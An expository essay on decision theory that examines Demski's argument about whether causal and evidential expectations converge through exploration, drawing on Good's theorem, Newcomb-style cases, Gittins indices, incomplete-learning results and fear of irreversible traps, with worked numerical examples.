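The argument also depends on p, the agent's credence that the evidential number is correct. The reason to explore may come from p alone, not from the gap, because an agent whose causal and evidential expectations agree could have the same reason if it thought an action might turn out better than expected.

But the gap does put a lower limit on p, at least when both expectations depend on a hidden state that stays the same from round to round. Suppose the doubtful action yields 8 in every round if the state is good and 3 in every round if it is bad. If the evidential expectation is 8, the agent must be certain that the state is good, given that it takes the action. Its overall credence in the good state therefore can't be lower than its probability of taking the action, which the same reasoning earlier limited to at most 3/8. An agent that gives the action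 a probability of 0.1 must have a p of at least 0.1, which is enough to justify a trial at a discount factor of 0.9.

This inference, which Demski does not draw, gives his argument only limited support, because the lower limit on p falls as the action becomes rarer. At a discount factor of 0.9, a trial is worthwhile only if p is above 0.0625, and an agent that gives the action a probability of 0.01 can have a lower p without inconsistency. It then avoids the action, and nothing in its beliefs forces it to reconsider. A more patient agent would explore at that credence, but if the action is rare enough, p can fall below that agent's threshold too.

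An agent may also be able to explain the gap between the two expectations. In Appel's example, going right usually means that a cosmic ray has scrambled the agent's circuits, so the evidential expectation of going right is −1,010. The agent can still be sure that it would lose only 10 by going right on purpose. It knows where the correlation comes from, so it has no reason to think that −1,010 might be the correct counterfactual value. A causal decision theorist could say the same of many other gaps, in which case the agent would have nothing to test.

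Demski can reply that the agents he has in mind, which are built on logical inductors, never dismiss a simple hypothesis completely. In a logical inductor, a hypothesis corresponds to a trader, and its influence depends on the trader's wealth. A program that looks up the evidential expectation and bets that the counterfactual expectation should equal it is very simple, so it would be among the traders. Its wealth might be tiny at first, but a patient enough agent needs only a tiny p.

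### Can the credence shrink too fast?

In the example, p can't fall while the agent avoids the doubtful action. The agent already knows that the safe action always yields 5, so taking it provides no evidence about the doubtful one. The agent therefore either tries the doubtful action at once or never does. In other problems, p can fall before the agent first tries the doubtful action.

Fudenberg and He construct a case in which this happens to an agent that rules nothing out. Options A and B can each pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent gives 90% credence to the hypothesis that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0. It spreads the other 10% evenly over all possible payoff probabilities for the two options. In fact A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1, but an agent that chooses optimally given these beliefs takes A forever, whatever its discount factor.

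Each payoff of 1/2 from A is exactly what the pessimistic hypothesis predicts, while most of the alternatives make other payoffs likely. By Bayes' rule, the agent's credence in the alternatives falls from 0.1 to about 0.036 after one such payoff, 0.0017 after ten and 0.00002 after a hundred. When the number of payoffs n is large, the credence falls roughly as 1/n².

Even a patient agent doesn't try B in the first round, when its credence in the alternatives is still 0.1, because it expects to lose little by waiting. If the pessimistic hypothesis is false, the agent expects to learn this from a payoff of 0 or 1 from A, after two rounds on average. It would rather wait for that evidence than accept the expected loss from trying B, but the evidence never comes. Patience doesn't help, since a patient agent doesn't mind a short wait. The agent would have no reason to wait if it didn't believe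 that A's payoffs were evidence about B.

In a logical inductor, a hypothesis can lose influence in another way. Demski describes a repeated Newcomb problem in which one trader bets on the evidential numbers, $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both. Suppose the agent takes one box and receives $10. If most of the market still believes that the boxes' contents don't depend on the choice, the price for taking both moves to $11, because the agent would have had the extra dollar as well. The trader was right about the action the agent took, but it loses what it bet on the other one, and no payoff ever corrects that price. Demski tried to show that such a trader would win in the end and could not, and he left the question open. (Newcomb problems also raise the question of whether a trial can settle anything.)

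Oesterheld and colleagues design their agent so that no hypothesis loses its influence permanently. In each round, the hypotheses bid up to their wealth for control of the choice. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth and would eventually be unable to win. But every hypothesis also gets an allowance in every round. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/n in round n, the second gets a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on. The allowances shrink towards zero, so the average loss from testing bad hypotheses does too. Yet each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

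Rewards in this theory run from 0 to 1, so the doubtful action's 8 and 3 become 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 0.8 and the action keeps yielding 0.3, so that each test uses up 0.5 of the hypothesis's allowance. The allowance over a million rounds comes to about 14.4, enough for 28 failed tests, and there will always eventually be enough for another. If the action yielded 0.8 instead, the hypothesis would break even on each test and could keep determining which action is chosen.

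This solves the problem of the shrinking credence, but in a different way from Demski's proposal. Demski's agent tries the action because it has calculated that the trial is worthwhile. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent aims only at the current round's reward, and it tests hypotheses because the rules of the auction require it to. It is more selective than an agent that tries every action at random, since it has to test only hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get. But it doesn't consider how much harm a failed test might do, so it would eventually press Demski's world-destroying button if a hypothesis promised a high enough reward for pressing it.

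## Do causal and evidential reasoners always want more information?

Demski's agent runs a trial only if it expects to gain from what it learns. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, a rational agent either values information it can get without giving anything up or is indifferent to it. When those conditions fail, both causal and evidential reasoners sometimes refuse such information.

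### Good's theorem

According to Good's theorem, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected payoff, and raises it if the evidence might change the choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds earlier versions of the theorem in a 1954 book by Leonard Savage and in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a 1931 paper.

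In the earlier example, the safe action yields 5 and the doubtful one yields 10 if the hidden condition holds, which has probability 0.3. Suppose the agent can run a free test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the condition holds. The test comes out positive with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A positive result raises the probability of the condition to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so the doubtful action is worth 6.3 and the agent takes it. After a negative result, the doubtful action is worth about 1, so the agent takes the safe one. The agent therefore expects 0.38 × 6.3 + 0.62 × 5, or about 5.5, with the test, compared with 5 without it.

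The proof generalises this calculation. Let r be the probability of a positive result. Let D⁺ and D⁻ be the doubtful action's expected payoffs after a positive and a negative result, and S⁺ and S⁻ the safe action's. Before the test, the expectation for each action is the average of its expectations afterwards:

D = r × D⁺ + (1 − r) × D⁻

S = r × S⁺ + (1 − r) × S⁻

An agent that looks first can take the better action after each result:

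Look = r × max(D⁺, S⁺) + (1 − r) × max(D⁻, S⁻)

Each maximum is at least as large as the D and the S inside it, so looking is worth at least as much as either action.

Trying the doubtful action involves some sacrifice, so the theorem could show at most that the information gained from it never has negative value.

### What the theorem assumes

Looking must not change the states. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs correctly and then to choose well. Finally, its payoffs must not depend on whether it has looked. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would rather not see a plot summary first, because the summary would spoil the novel.

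Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out that the proof also requires exact observation. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, and an agent whose glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring ones. If the hand points at 52, the agent is left with 51, 52 and 53, so it gives a probability of 2/3 to an odd number. It will then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 on odd, and lose. It would lose in the same way wherever the hand pointed, so it should neither look nor bet. The example works only if the agent can't tell exactly which directions its glance has ruled out, since otherwise it could work out that the hand is at 52. Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle, that an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Looking is a good idea when it lets the agent do this.

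The proof also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and maximises expected payoff. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities.

More importantly here, the proof also uses the same probabilities for the hidden condition whether or not the agent looks, so the decision to look must not be evidence about the condition, even if looking has no effect on it. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, calls an act "symptomatic" if it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. He showed that a causal reasoner may turn down a free observation when looking is symptomatic.

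### A causal reasoner that refuses to look

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, gives a simplified version of Maher's case. A psychologist, Finkelstein, has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, gaining 1 if right and losing 2 if wrong, so the bet is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 2/3. Before deciding, the agent may look in the white box for free. Finkelstein has predicted whether the agent will look, and if he predicted that it would, he left the black box's coin heads up.

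Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it will look or not. It gives heads a probability of 0.9 if it looks and 0.1 if it doesn't, which makes 0.5 overall. Suppose also that the white box's coin is too weak a clue to change the bet. If the agent looks, it will be about 90% sure of heads and will bet. But a causal reasoner that is still deciding whether to look treats the black box's coin as fixed, with a 0.5 probability of heads. By that figure the bet it would go on to make is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. If it doesn't look, it won't bet and will get 0, so it refuses to look. (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz calculates −0.777 for looking, but his probabilities after the two possible observations, 0.8 and 0.4, don't average to 0.9.)

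The causal reasoner refuses to look because it disagrees with the belief it would form by looking. An evidential reasoner assigns looking a value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so it looks. If Finkelstein's predictions are as good as the causal reasoner thinks, people who look and bet gain 0.7 on average, so refusing costs the causal reasoner money.

It is sometimes sensible to refuse information. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window to see whether it was raining, and $2 in a white box if she did not. The agent may take one box. People who don't look take the white box and usually leave with $2, while people who look take the black box and usually leave with $1. A causal reasoner who is 50% sure of each prediction expects $1 from not looking and 50 cents from looking. An evidential reasoner also prefers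 not to look.

Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general. His proof doesn't cover these cases, because it gives the states the same probabilities whether or not the agent looks. Schwarz also rejects the proof on the grounds that looking can lower the agent's expected payoff even when it isn't symptomatic. Suppose a psychologist knows which of two boxes the agent would pick without any evidence, and has put $1 there. A 90% reliable note names the box with the dollar. The agent can expect $1 if it ignores the note and 90 cents if it reads and follows it.

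Maher's remedy is to give the causal reasoner control over its later choices. If the agent could look and commit to not betting, looking would leave it no worse off. He proves that a causal reasoner with such control never turns down a free observation.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz instead adds a rule to causal decision theory that forbids choosing an option if, supposing that the agent chooses it, another option has a higher causal expectation. Supposing that the agent looks, the probability of heads is 0.9, so looking is worth 0.7, not looking is worth 0, and looking is permissible. He proves that looking at free evidence is always permissible, provided that the later choice (here, the bet) is not itself evidence about the states. When the agent values both options by the probabilities it would have if it looked, the decision to look gives it no further evidence, so Good's reasoning applies again.

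The rule doesn't require the agent to look. If the agent supposes that it won't look, the probability of heads is 0.1 and looking and then betting would be worth −1.7, so not looking is also permissible. The rule can also forbid every option. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz cites a case by Andy Egan in which pressing a button would kill all psychopaths, and the agent believes that only a psychopath would press it. If the agent decides to press, it expects to die and would rather not press. If it decides not to press, it is confident that it isn't a psychopath, so pressing looks better.

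### An evidential reasoner that pays not to know

Skyrms noted that an evidential reasoner in Newcomb's problem would refuse a free look inside the large box. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version in which the reasoner pays to avoid looking. The experimenters will reveal the contents of the large box unless the reasoner gives them $1, and the predictor has foreseen both whether the reasoner will pay and which boxes the reasoner will take.

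Suppose the small box holds $1 and the large box holds either $10 or nothing, which are Demski's amounts, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. An evidential reasoner that looks first will take both boxes whatever it sees, since the small box adds $1 either way. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so the large box has only a 10% chance of being full, and the reasoner expects 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = $2. If it doesn't look, it will take only the large box and expect $9. It would therefore pay a $1 fee to avoid looking, since it would still expect $8. A causal reasoner would take both boxes with or without the information, so it has no reason to pay.

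The evidential reasoner pays to stop itself from later making a choice that it now considers bad. If it could commit itself to taking one box whatever it saw, looking would also be worth $9, and the reasoner would keep its dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that paying is understandable when the reasoner can't commit itself, and they think a different case is a stronger objection to evidential decision theory.

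In that case, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John. A light flashes twice in his cell, and each flash is red with 90% probability if he will be tortured and 10% if he won't. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red as well. The kidnappers erase his memory between flashes, and he is sure that he would make the same choice each time. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, a red light is weaker evidence, because he may have rigged the device earlier. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that, in a version where the two flashes differ in brightness, a red light means about an 87% chance of torture if he pays. An evidential reasoner therefore pays, although people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't.

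No later choice depends on what John learns, so a commitment wouldn't help him. Isaacs and Levinstein say that a rule like Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust such rules because the rules can forbid every option. They conclude that evidential decision theory is mistaken.

### Which expectation should the agent use to price a trial?

Finkelstein's boxes are worth −0.5 to a causal reasoner that looks and 0.7 to an evidential reasoner that looks. Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, gives the general reason, which is that a causal reasoner weights each possible finding by its probability, while an evidential reasoner weights it by its probability given that the agent looks.

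For a trial of the doubtful action, the two also disagree about the immediate cost. Suppose the hidden condition is permanent and one trial reveals whether it holds. At the earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, a trial is worth this much more than always taking the safe action:

| Discount factor | By the counterfactual expectation | By the evidential expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 7 |
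| 0.9 | 11.5 | 39 |

An agent that used the evidential column would take the doubtful action even if it cared only about the current round, so it would need no argument for exploring. Demski's argument is for agents that choose by their counterfactual expectations. They should use the counterfactual column, because using the other would assume that the evidential number is right, which is what the trial is supposed to test. Here the choice of column matters only if the discount factor is below about 0.57, because above that a trial is worthwhile on either calculation. The roles are reversed for an evidential reasoner considering an action whose evidential expectation is 3 and whose counterfactual expectation is 8. It should use the 3 to decide whether a trial is worthwhile, and it too will explore only if it is patient enough.

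Demski's argument faces a difficulty. A hidden state makes causal and evidential expectations differ only if taking the action is evidence about that state. The trial is therefore symptomatic, and Good's theorem doesn't apply to it. Could a causal reasoner refuse a trial for the same reason it refuses to look in Finkelstein's white box?

A causal reasoner would not refuse a trial that settles the question. It refuses to look in the white box because, after looking, it would still be relying on a belief that it now rejects. If looking revealed the black box's coin instead, the agent would bet only on heads, and looking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 by its present probabilities. Once the agent knows the state, it makes the choice it would have wanted beforehand.

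A trial with a noisy result is less safe. Suppose the doubtful action pays 10 in 80% of rounds if the state is good and in 30% if it is bad, for averages of 8 and 3. The agent gives the good state a probability of 0.1, but 0.9 given that it takes the action. Because 0.9 takes a lot of evidence to overturn, an agent in the bad state will keep taking the action for five or six rounds on average before it gives up, losing about 2 each time. By its present probabilities, at a discount factor of 0.9, it expects to lose about 7 this way and gain at most 3, so it refuses the trial. At 0.99 it expects to lose about 10 and gain almost 30, so it accepts. Patience solves the problem in this case because the evidence from the payoffs eventually outweighs the 0.9 belief, which the agent distrusts before it acts.

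The refusals that depend on the difference between causal and evidential reasoning all come from Newcomblike choices. Most involve a predictor, and John's case needs memory loss or, in a variant, a twin who makes the same choices. Neither kind of reasoner has these reasons to refuse in an ordinary repeated choice, where the agent remembers earlier rounds and its decision to try an action reveals nothing about what the action will yield. In such a choice, a hidden state also creates no gap between the causal and evidential expectations. An agent whose expectations differ because of a hidden state therefore believes, perhaps wrongly, that its choice is Newcomblike. Unless the agent is patient, that belief is enough to make it refuse a noisy trial, even when there is no predictor and the correlation it fears does not exist.

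## Why can a shortsighted agent stay wrong for ever?

Suppose the agent in the running example has a credence of only 0.05 that the doubtful action yields 8 and not 3. A trial could bring a lasting gain of 3 per round or a single loss of 2, and the agent finds it worthwhile only if its discount factor is above about 0.92. At 0.9, the lasting gain has a discounted total of 30, so the expected gain is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 and the expected loss is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The agent expects a trial to leave it 0.4 worse off, so it takes the safe action.

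The shortsighted agent learns nothing from the safe payoff, so it makes the same choice in every later round. Its counterfactual expectation for the untried action stays a little above 3, and its evidential expectation stays at 8. An agent with the same beliefs but a discount factor of 0.95 would try the action in the first round and keep choosing it if it yielded 8.

The agent must also be more patient if the choice comes up less often. If it faces the choice only once every ten rounds, it weights the next occasion by its discount factor raised to the tenth power, so it needs a discount factor above about 0.992 per round to find the same trial worthwhile.

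### Giving up after bad luck

In this example, a single trial is enough to learn the truth. But when payoffs vary from round to round, an agent can try the better option, get an unlucky payoff and never choose that option again.

Suppose an agent chooses between a familiar option, which it knows succeeds 45% of the time, and a new one. It thinks the new option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent has a discount factor of 0, so it picks whichever option has the higher estimated success rate. By Bayes' rule, its estimate for the new option after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

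| Results from the new option | Estimated success rate | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/2 = 0.50 | New option |
| Failure | 1/3 = 0.33 | Familiar option, forever |
| Success | 2/3 = 0.67 | New option |
| Success, failure | 2/4 = 0.50 | New option |
| Success, failure, failure | 2/5 = 0.40 | Familiar option, forever |

If the new option's true success rate is 0.8, the agent fails on the first trial with probability 0.2. It succeeds and then fails twice with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. The chance that it abandons the better option within three trials is therefore 0.232. Later runs of bad luck raise the total only to about 0.247, because an agent that survives the first few trials soon has an estimate close to 0.8.

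In this example, the agent's causal and evidential expectations agree throughout, because the decision to try the new option isn't evidence about its success rate. After one failure both are 0.33, which is far too low, so an agent's two expectations can converge without being accurate.

### The Gittins index

A patient agent would persist after one failure, and the statistician John Gittins found a way to calculate how long it should do so. His method applies to bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, the agent picks one of several options with uncertain payoffs and learns only about the option it picks.

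The Gittins index of an uncertain option is the sure payoff per round at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the option, with the freedom to switch to the sure payoff at any later time. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states Gittins's theorem for a choice between one sure payoff and one uncertain option. The best policy is to try the option as long as its index is above the sure payoff, and to take the sure payoff once the index is below it. With several independent options, the best policy is always to pick the one with the highest index.

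For the doubtful action, the index G is the sure payoff at which a trial exactly breaks even:

p × (8 − G)/(1 − γ) = (1 − p) × (G − 3)

At p = 0.05, the index is 3.25 for a discount factor of 0, 4.72 for 0.9, 5.56 for 0.95 and 7.20 for 0.99. It passes the safe payoff of 5 at a discount factor of about 0.92, the threshold found above. The index equals the option's expected payoff when the discount factor is 0, and anything above that is a bonus for what the agent might learn.

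For the new option with the unknown success rate, the index falls with each failure:

| Failures at the start | Index at discount factor 0 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The agent gives up when the index drops below 0.45. With a discount factor of 0, one failure at the start is enough. At 0.9 it takes two, and at 0.99 it takes four. If the true success rate is 0.8, the probability of starting with that many failures is 0.2, 0.04 and 0.0016 respectively.

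This probability stays above zero for every discount factor below 1. After k failures in a row, the agent's credence that the new option is better than the familiar one is 0.55 raised to the power k + 1. Even if the new option always succeeded, switching to it would be worth only 0.55/(1 − γ) more than staying with the familiar one. The value of further trials therefore shrinks towards zero as failures accumulate, while the expected loss from the next trial approaches 0.45. A long enough run of failures always makes the agent stop, and an option that succeeds 80% of the time can produce such a run.

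### Incomplete learning

Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild introduced the topic to economics in 1974 with the case of a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. He showed that a seller who experiments optimally between two prices may never find out which is better.

Later theorems cover many more cases. In *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, Banks and Sundaram (1992) consider an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate and chooses among independent options, each of which is one of finitely many types. They prove that whichever option an optimal policy selects at any point has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. A diner following an optimal policy may therefore eat at the first restaurant for life, even if the one next door is better. If higher payoffs are always evidence of a better type, better options are more likely to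 remain optimal forever, but without that condition a worse type can be more likely to do so.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, give a simple proof that optimal learning is incomplete in the discounted bandit problem. Their result extends Rothschild's, which covered two options that either succeed or fail, and Banks and Sundaram's, which applied only when the agent starts with finitely many hypotheses.

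Bandit problems belong to a wider class in which an agent's actions affect both its payoff and what it observes. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) proves that under general conditions an optimal agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Learning everything is optimal in only some problems.

Battigalli and Lanzani (2016), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, describe where such an agent ends up. They assume finitely many actions, outcomes and hypotheses, and conditions that don't change from round to round. The agent observes its payoffs, gives the true hypothesis some credence at the start and has a unique optimal policy. Its beliefs then settle with probability 1. If the final beliefs always leave a single best action for the current round, the agent's behavior settles too, in a state that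 meets two conditions:

1. The action has the highest expected payoff this round, given the agent's beliefs.
2. Every hypothesis the agent still believes possible correctly predicts what it observes when it takes that action.

The second condition doesn't restrict beliefs about other actions. In the running example, an agent that takes the safe action forever can have a counterfactual expectation of 3 for the doubtful action and still meet both conditions, whatever the doubtful action would really yield.

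The proof starts from the fact that an agent can't expect its credences to move in a particular direction, because it would already have moved them. By a standard theorem, such credences must eventually settle. Once they do, the agent learns nothing from the actions it keeps taking, so it must be taking them only for their immediate payoff. A patient agent therefore ends up choosing as a shortsighted agent with the same final beliefs would, and its patience affects only which beliefs those are.

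Battigalli and Lanzani's example also shows that excessive pessimism is more likely to last than excessive optimism. A safe action yields 2, while a risky one yields either 3 or 0. The pessimistic hypothesis is that the risky action yields 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5. The optimistic hypothesis is that it does so five times in six, for an average of 2.5. If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, an agent that starts with the risky action will stop taking it, with probability 1. If the optimistic hypothesis is true, the agent may take the risky action forever and learn the truth, or an early run of zeros may make it switch permanently to the safe action. Each zero triples the odds in favor of the pessimistic hypothesis. A more patient agent tolerates more zeros before switching, but enough of them will always make it stop taking the risky action.

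### How farsighted is sufficiently farsighted?

Demski conjectured that the two expectations converge if the agent is "sufficiently farsighted". When one trial settles the question, this can mean a discount factor above some threshold, such as 0.92. The theorems on incomplete learning show that many problems with noisy payoffs have no such threshold, because at every discount factor below 1 the agent might still give up on the better option.

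The phrase can still describe a limit. For any chance above zero, such as one in a thousand, there is a discount factor above which the agent is less likely than that to wrongly abandon the new option. The index is never lower than the estimated success rate, so the agent gives up only if its estimate is below 0.45. A more patient agent's index stays above 0.45 through more failures, so a very patient agent can give up only after many trials. If the true rate is 0.8, the chance that the estimate is below 0.45 shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows.

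The required discount factor varies by problem, and is higher if the two options are nearly equal or the agent starts out more pessimistic. This reading also depends on the agent learning nothing about the new option from the familiar one. In Fudenberg and He's case, where the agent keeps waiting for the familiar option to produce evidence about the other, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

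Complete learning is possible for an agent that doesn't discount. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls it a "myth" that the Gittins index leads to incomplete learning in general, citing F. P. Kelly's 1981 proof that the undiscounted version of the rule leads to complete learning.

An impatient agent could also learn the truth while giving up very little expected payoff. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) prove that for any margin, however small, some policy comes within that margin of the best expected payoff and still reveals every fact that the agent's observations could reveal. Suppose the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 schedules its trial for a hundred rounds from now. The expected loss of 0.4, discounted over a hundred rounds, is about 0.00001. But when that round arrives, the expected loss will again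 be 0.4 and the agent will want to cancel the trial, so it would have to bind itself in advance. Easley and Kiefer add that other policies come equally close to the best payoff and behave very differently in the long run, so requiring nearly optimal behavior doesn't determine whether the agent learns.

### Experiments that fade away

An agent in a bandit problem stops learning when it abandons an option. An agent that can vary its action by small degrees may keep experimenting forever without learning the truth, like the firm whose advertising experiments keep getting smaller.

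Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, study problems in which one action is uninformative because every hypothesis predicts the same results from it. At certain "critical" beliefs, that action is also the best one for the current round. An agent whose beliefs are close to critical chooses an almost uninformative action, so its beliefs hardly change, and they change less each round as they get closer to critical.

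The agent's belief can converge to the critical belief even if steps towards and away from it are equally likely. Suppose each observation either halves the distance between the two or increases it by half. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Over many rounds the distance shrinks towards zero, and the agent never finds out which hypothesis is true.

Loertscher and McLennan call this a "learning trap", though it doesn't involve irreversible harm. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, if such a trap exists for an agent that ignores the future (a discount factor of 0), it also exists for agents that give the future a little weight (small positive discount factors). For an agent with a discount factor close to 1, choosing an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake, and the best policy jumps from one side of the uninformative action to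 the other.

Agents that never value information can get stuck in a similar way. *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* considers a decision maker that estimates an unknown quantity after each round and then acts as if the estimate were right. With positive probability, the estimates converge to a value, possibly a wrong one, at which the chosen action gives no information about the quantity.

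### False beliefs in games

Other people's reactions can be as hard to learn about as an untried option. A shopkeeper who never raises prices doesn't find out how customers would respond. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a state of a game in which each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The players may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but since nobody does, they never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. The end state in Battigalli and Lanzani's theorem is the single-agent version of this.

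A Nash equilibrium is more demanding because each player's strategy must be best given what the others would actually do. *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) models a large population whose members live for a limited time, meet random opponents and learn only from their own matches. If lives are long and players are very patient, the population's behavior approximates a Nash equilibrium. This result describes the population as a whole, which always includes newcomers who are still learning.

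*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) explains which superstitions patience can and can't remove. In one example, a society teaches its children that lightning strikes criminals. Impatient people never test this belief. Patient people commit a few crimes when young, find that lightning strikes the guilty and the innocent alike, and carry on committing crimes, so the superstition doesn't survive.

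The Code of Hammurabi, from ancient Babylon, relied on a more durable false belief. A man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. Suppose the river drowns half the accused, guilty or not, and an accuser values his own death at −10 and falsely accusing an enemy at 2. He expects −5 from naming the real criminal, who has an even chance of surviving, and 2 − 5 = −3 from naming an innocent enemy, so he lies. But if he believes that the river always spares the innocent, he expects 2 − 10 = −8 from the lie, which is worse than −5, so he tells the truth.

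A single false accusation would test this belief, and if it succeeded, lying would be worth 2 more than telling the truth on every later occasion. But an accuser can act only after a crime, and fear of the river keeps crime rare. If an accuser has a discount factor of 0.99 and the next crime is a thousand rounds away, payoffs from that crime have a weight of about 0.00004. The paper shows that beliefs like this one can survive however patient the players are, because greater patience doesn't make the chances to use the knowledge frequent enough.

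The sums that determined the bookmaker's profits also determine how often players experiment. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, point out that if every player experiments with probability 1/t in round t, those who regularly get to act will experiment infinitely often. A player who gets to act only when someone else experiments will experiment with probability of about 1/t², and so only finitely many times. Demski's agent likewise needs both a reason to try the action and enough occasions to do so.

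### Should the agent explore anyway?

Demski accepts that a shortsighted agent shouldn't explore deliberately, and that its two expectations may then differ forever. This is right by the agent's own standards. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a credence of 0.05, a trial leaves the agent 0.4 worse off on average, even counting the value of everything it might learn. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same trial is worth 0.05 × 300 − 1.9 = 13.1, so an owner who cares more about later rounds than their machine does might reasonably want it to make the trial. But a low discount factor needn't be a defect. If there is a 20% chance each round that the choice will never come up again, even an agent that cares equally about all rounds should discount the next one by 0.8.

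Demski grants that the evidential expectation of such an agent also rests on little information, and a tiny change in the agent's beliefs can change it a lot. In the version where the doubtful action pays 10 if a hidden condition holds, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.001 to taking the action. An evidential expectation of 8 means that it gives a probability of 0.0008 to taking the action while the condition holds. If that probability were 0.0003, the evidential expectation would be 3, the same as the counterfactual one. The agent has no experience to settle a difference of 0.0005, so it has little reason to move its counterfactual expectation towards the evidential one.

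## Why can the fear of a trap stop even a patient agent from learning?

The shortsighted agent would try the doubtful action if it were more patient, but an agent that suspects a trap may refuse no matter how patient it is.

Suppose the agent in the running example gives a credence of t to a third hypothesis. On this hypothesis, taking the doubtful action once means a payoff of 0 in that round and in every later round, whatever the agent does next. As before, it gives a credence of p to an average of 8, and it gives the rest to an average of 3. If the action is a trap, the agent loses 5 in every round, which is worth 5/(1 − γ). The trial therefore pays if

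3p − 5t > 2 × (1 − γ) × (1 − p − t)

The right side is never negative, so a trial can be worthwhile only if 3p is greater than 5t. The right side approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so a very patient agent needs to make only that comparison. With p = 0.05, the trial is not worthwhile at any discount factor if t is 0.03 or more. With the same p and t = 0.02, it is worthwhile if the discount factor is above about 0.973, compared with 0.92 when there is no trap.

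| Discount factor | Value of a trial at t = 0 | At t = 0.02 | At t = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| 0.99 | 13.1 | 3.1 | −6.8 |
| 0.999 | 148.1 | 48.1 | −51.8 |

Patience helps an agent that fears only a failed trial, because a single loss of 2 is small next to a lasting gain. But a trap's loss lasts as long as the gain, so patience gives more weight to both, and at t = 0.04 a more patient agent has more reason to stay away.

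This depends on the harm being permanent. Suppose the trap paid 0 for 1,000 rounds and the agent could then return to the safe action. An agent with a discount factor above about 0.9987 would then be justified in running the trial, even with a credence of 0.04 in the trap. A worse trap would rule out the trial at a lower credence. If it paid −1,000 in every round instead of 0, a credence of 0.00015 would be enough, and if there were no limit to how bad the trap could be, any credence above zero would be enough.

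Demski accepts this consequence, as he does for shortsighted agents.

### Real traps and feared ones

The calculation uses only the agent's beliefs, which may understate or overstate the danger. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has never considered that the doubtful action might be a trap tries it in the first round, and if it is a trap, the agent loses 5 per round from then on. If the action would yield 8 but the agent's t is 0.04, the agent forgoes 3 per round, a total of 300 at that discount factor.

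The agent discovers the first mistake immediately, though too late to help, but it may never discover the second. When it takes the safe action, it receives 5, as all three hypotheses predicted, so by Bayes' rule t stays at exactly 0.04. Only the result of trying the feared action could lower t, and the agent is too afraid to try it. A false belief that this action yields 3 also goes untested while the agent avoids it, but a patient enough agent will test that belief. Even that agent won't try the action if it believes strongly enough that the action is a trap.

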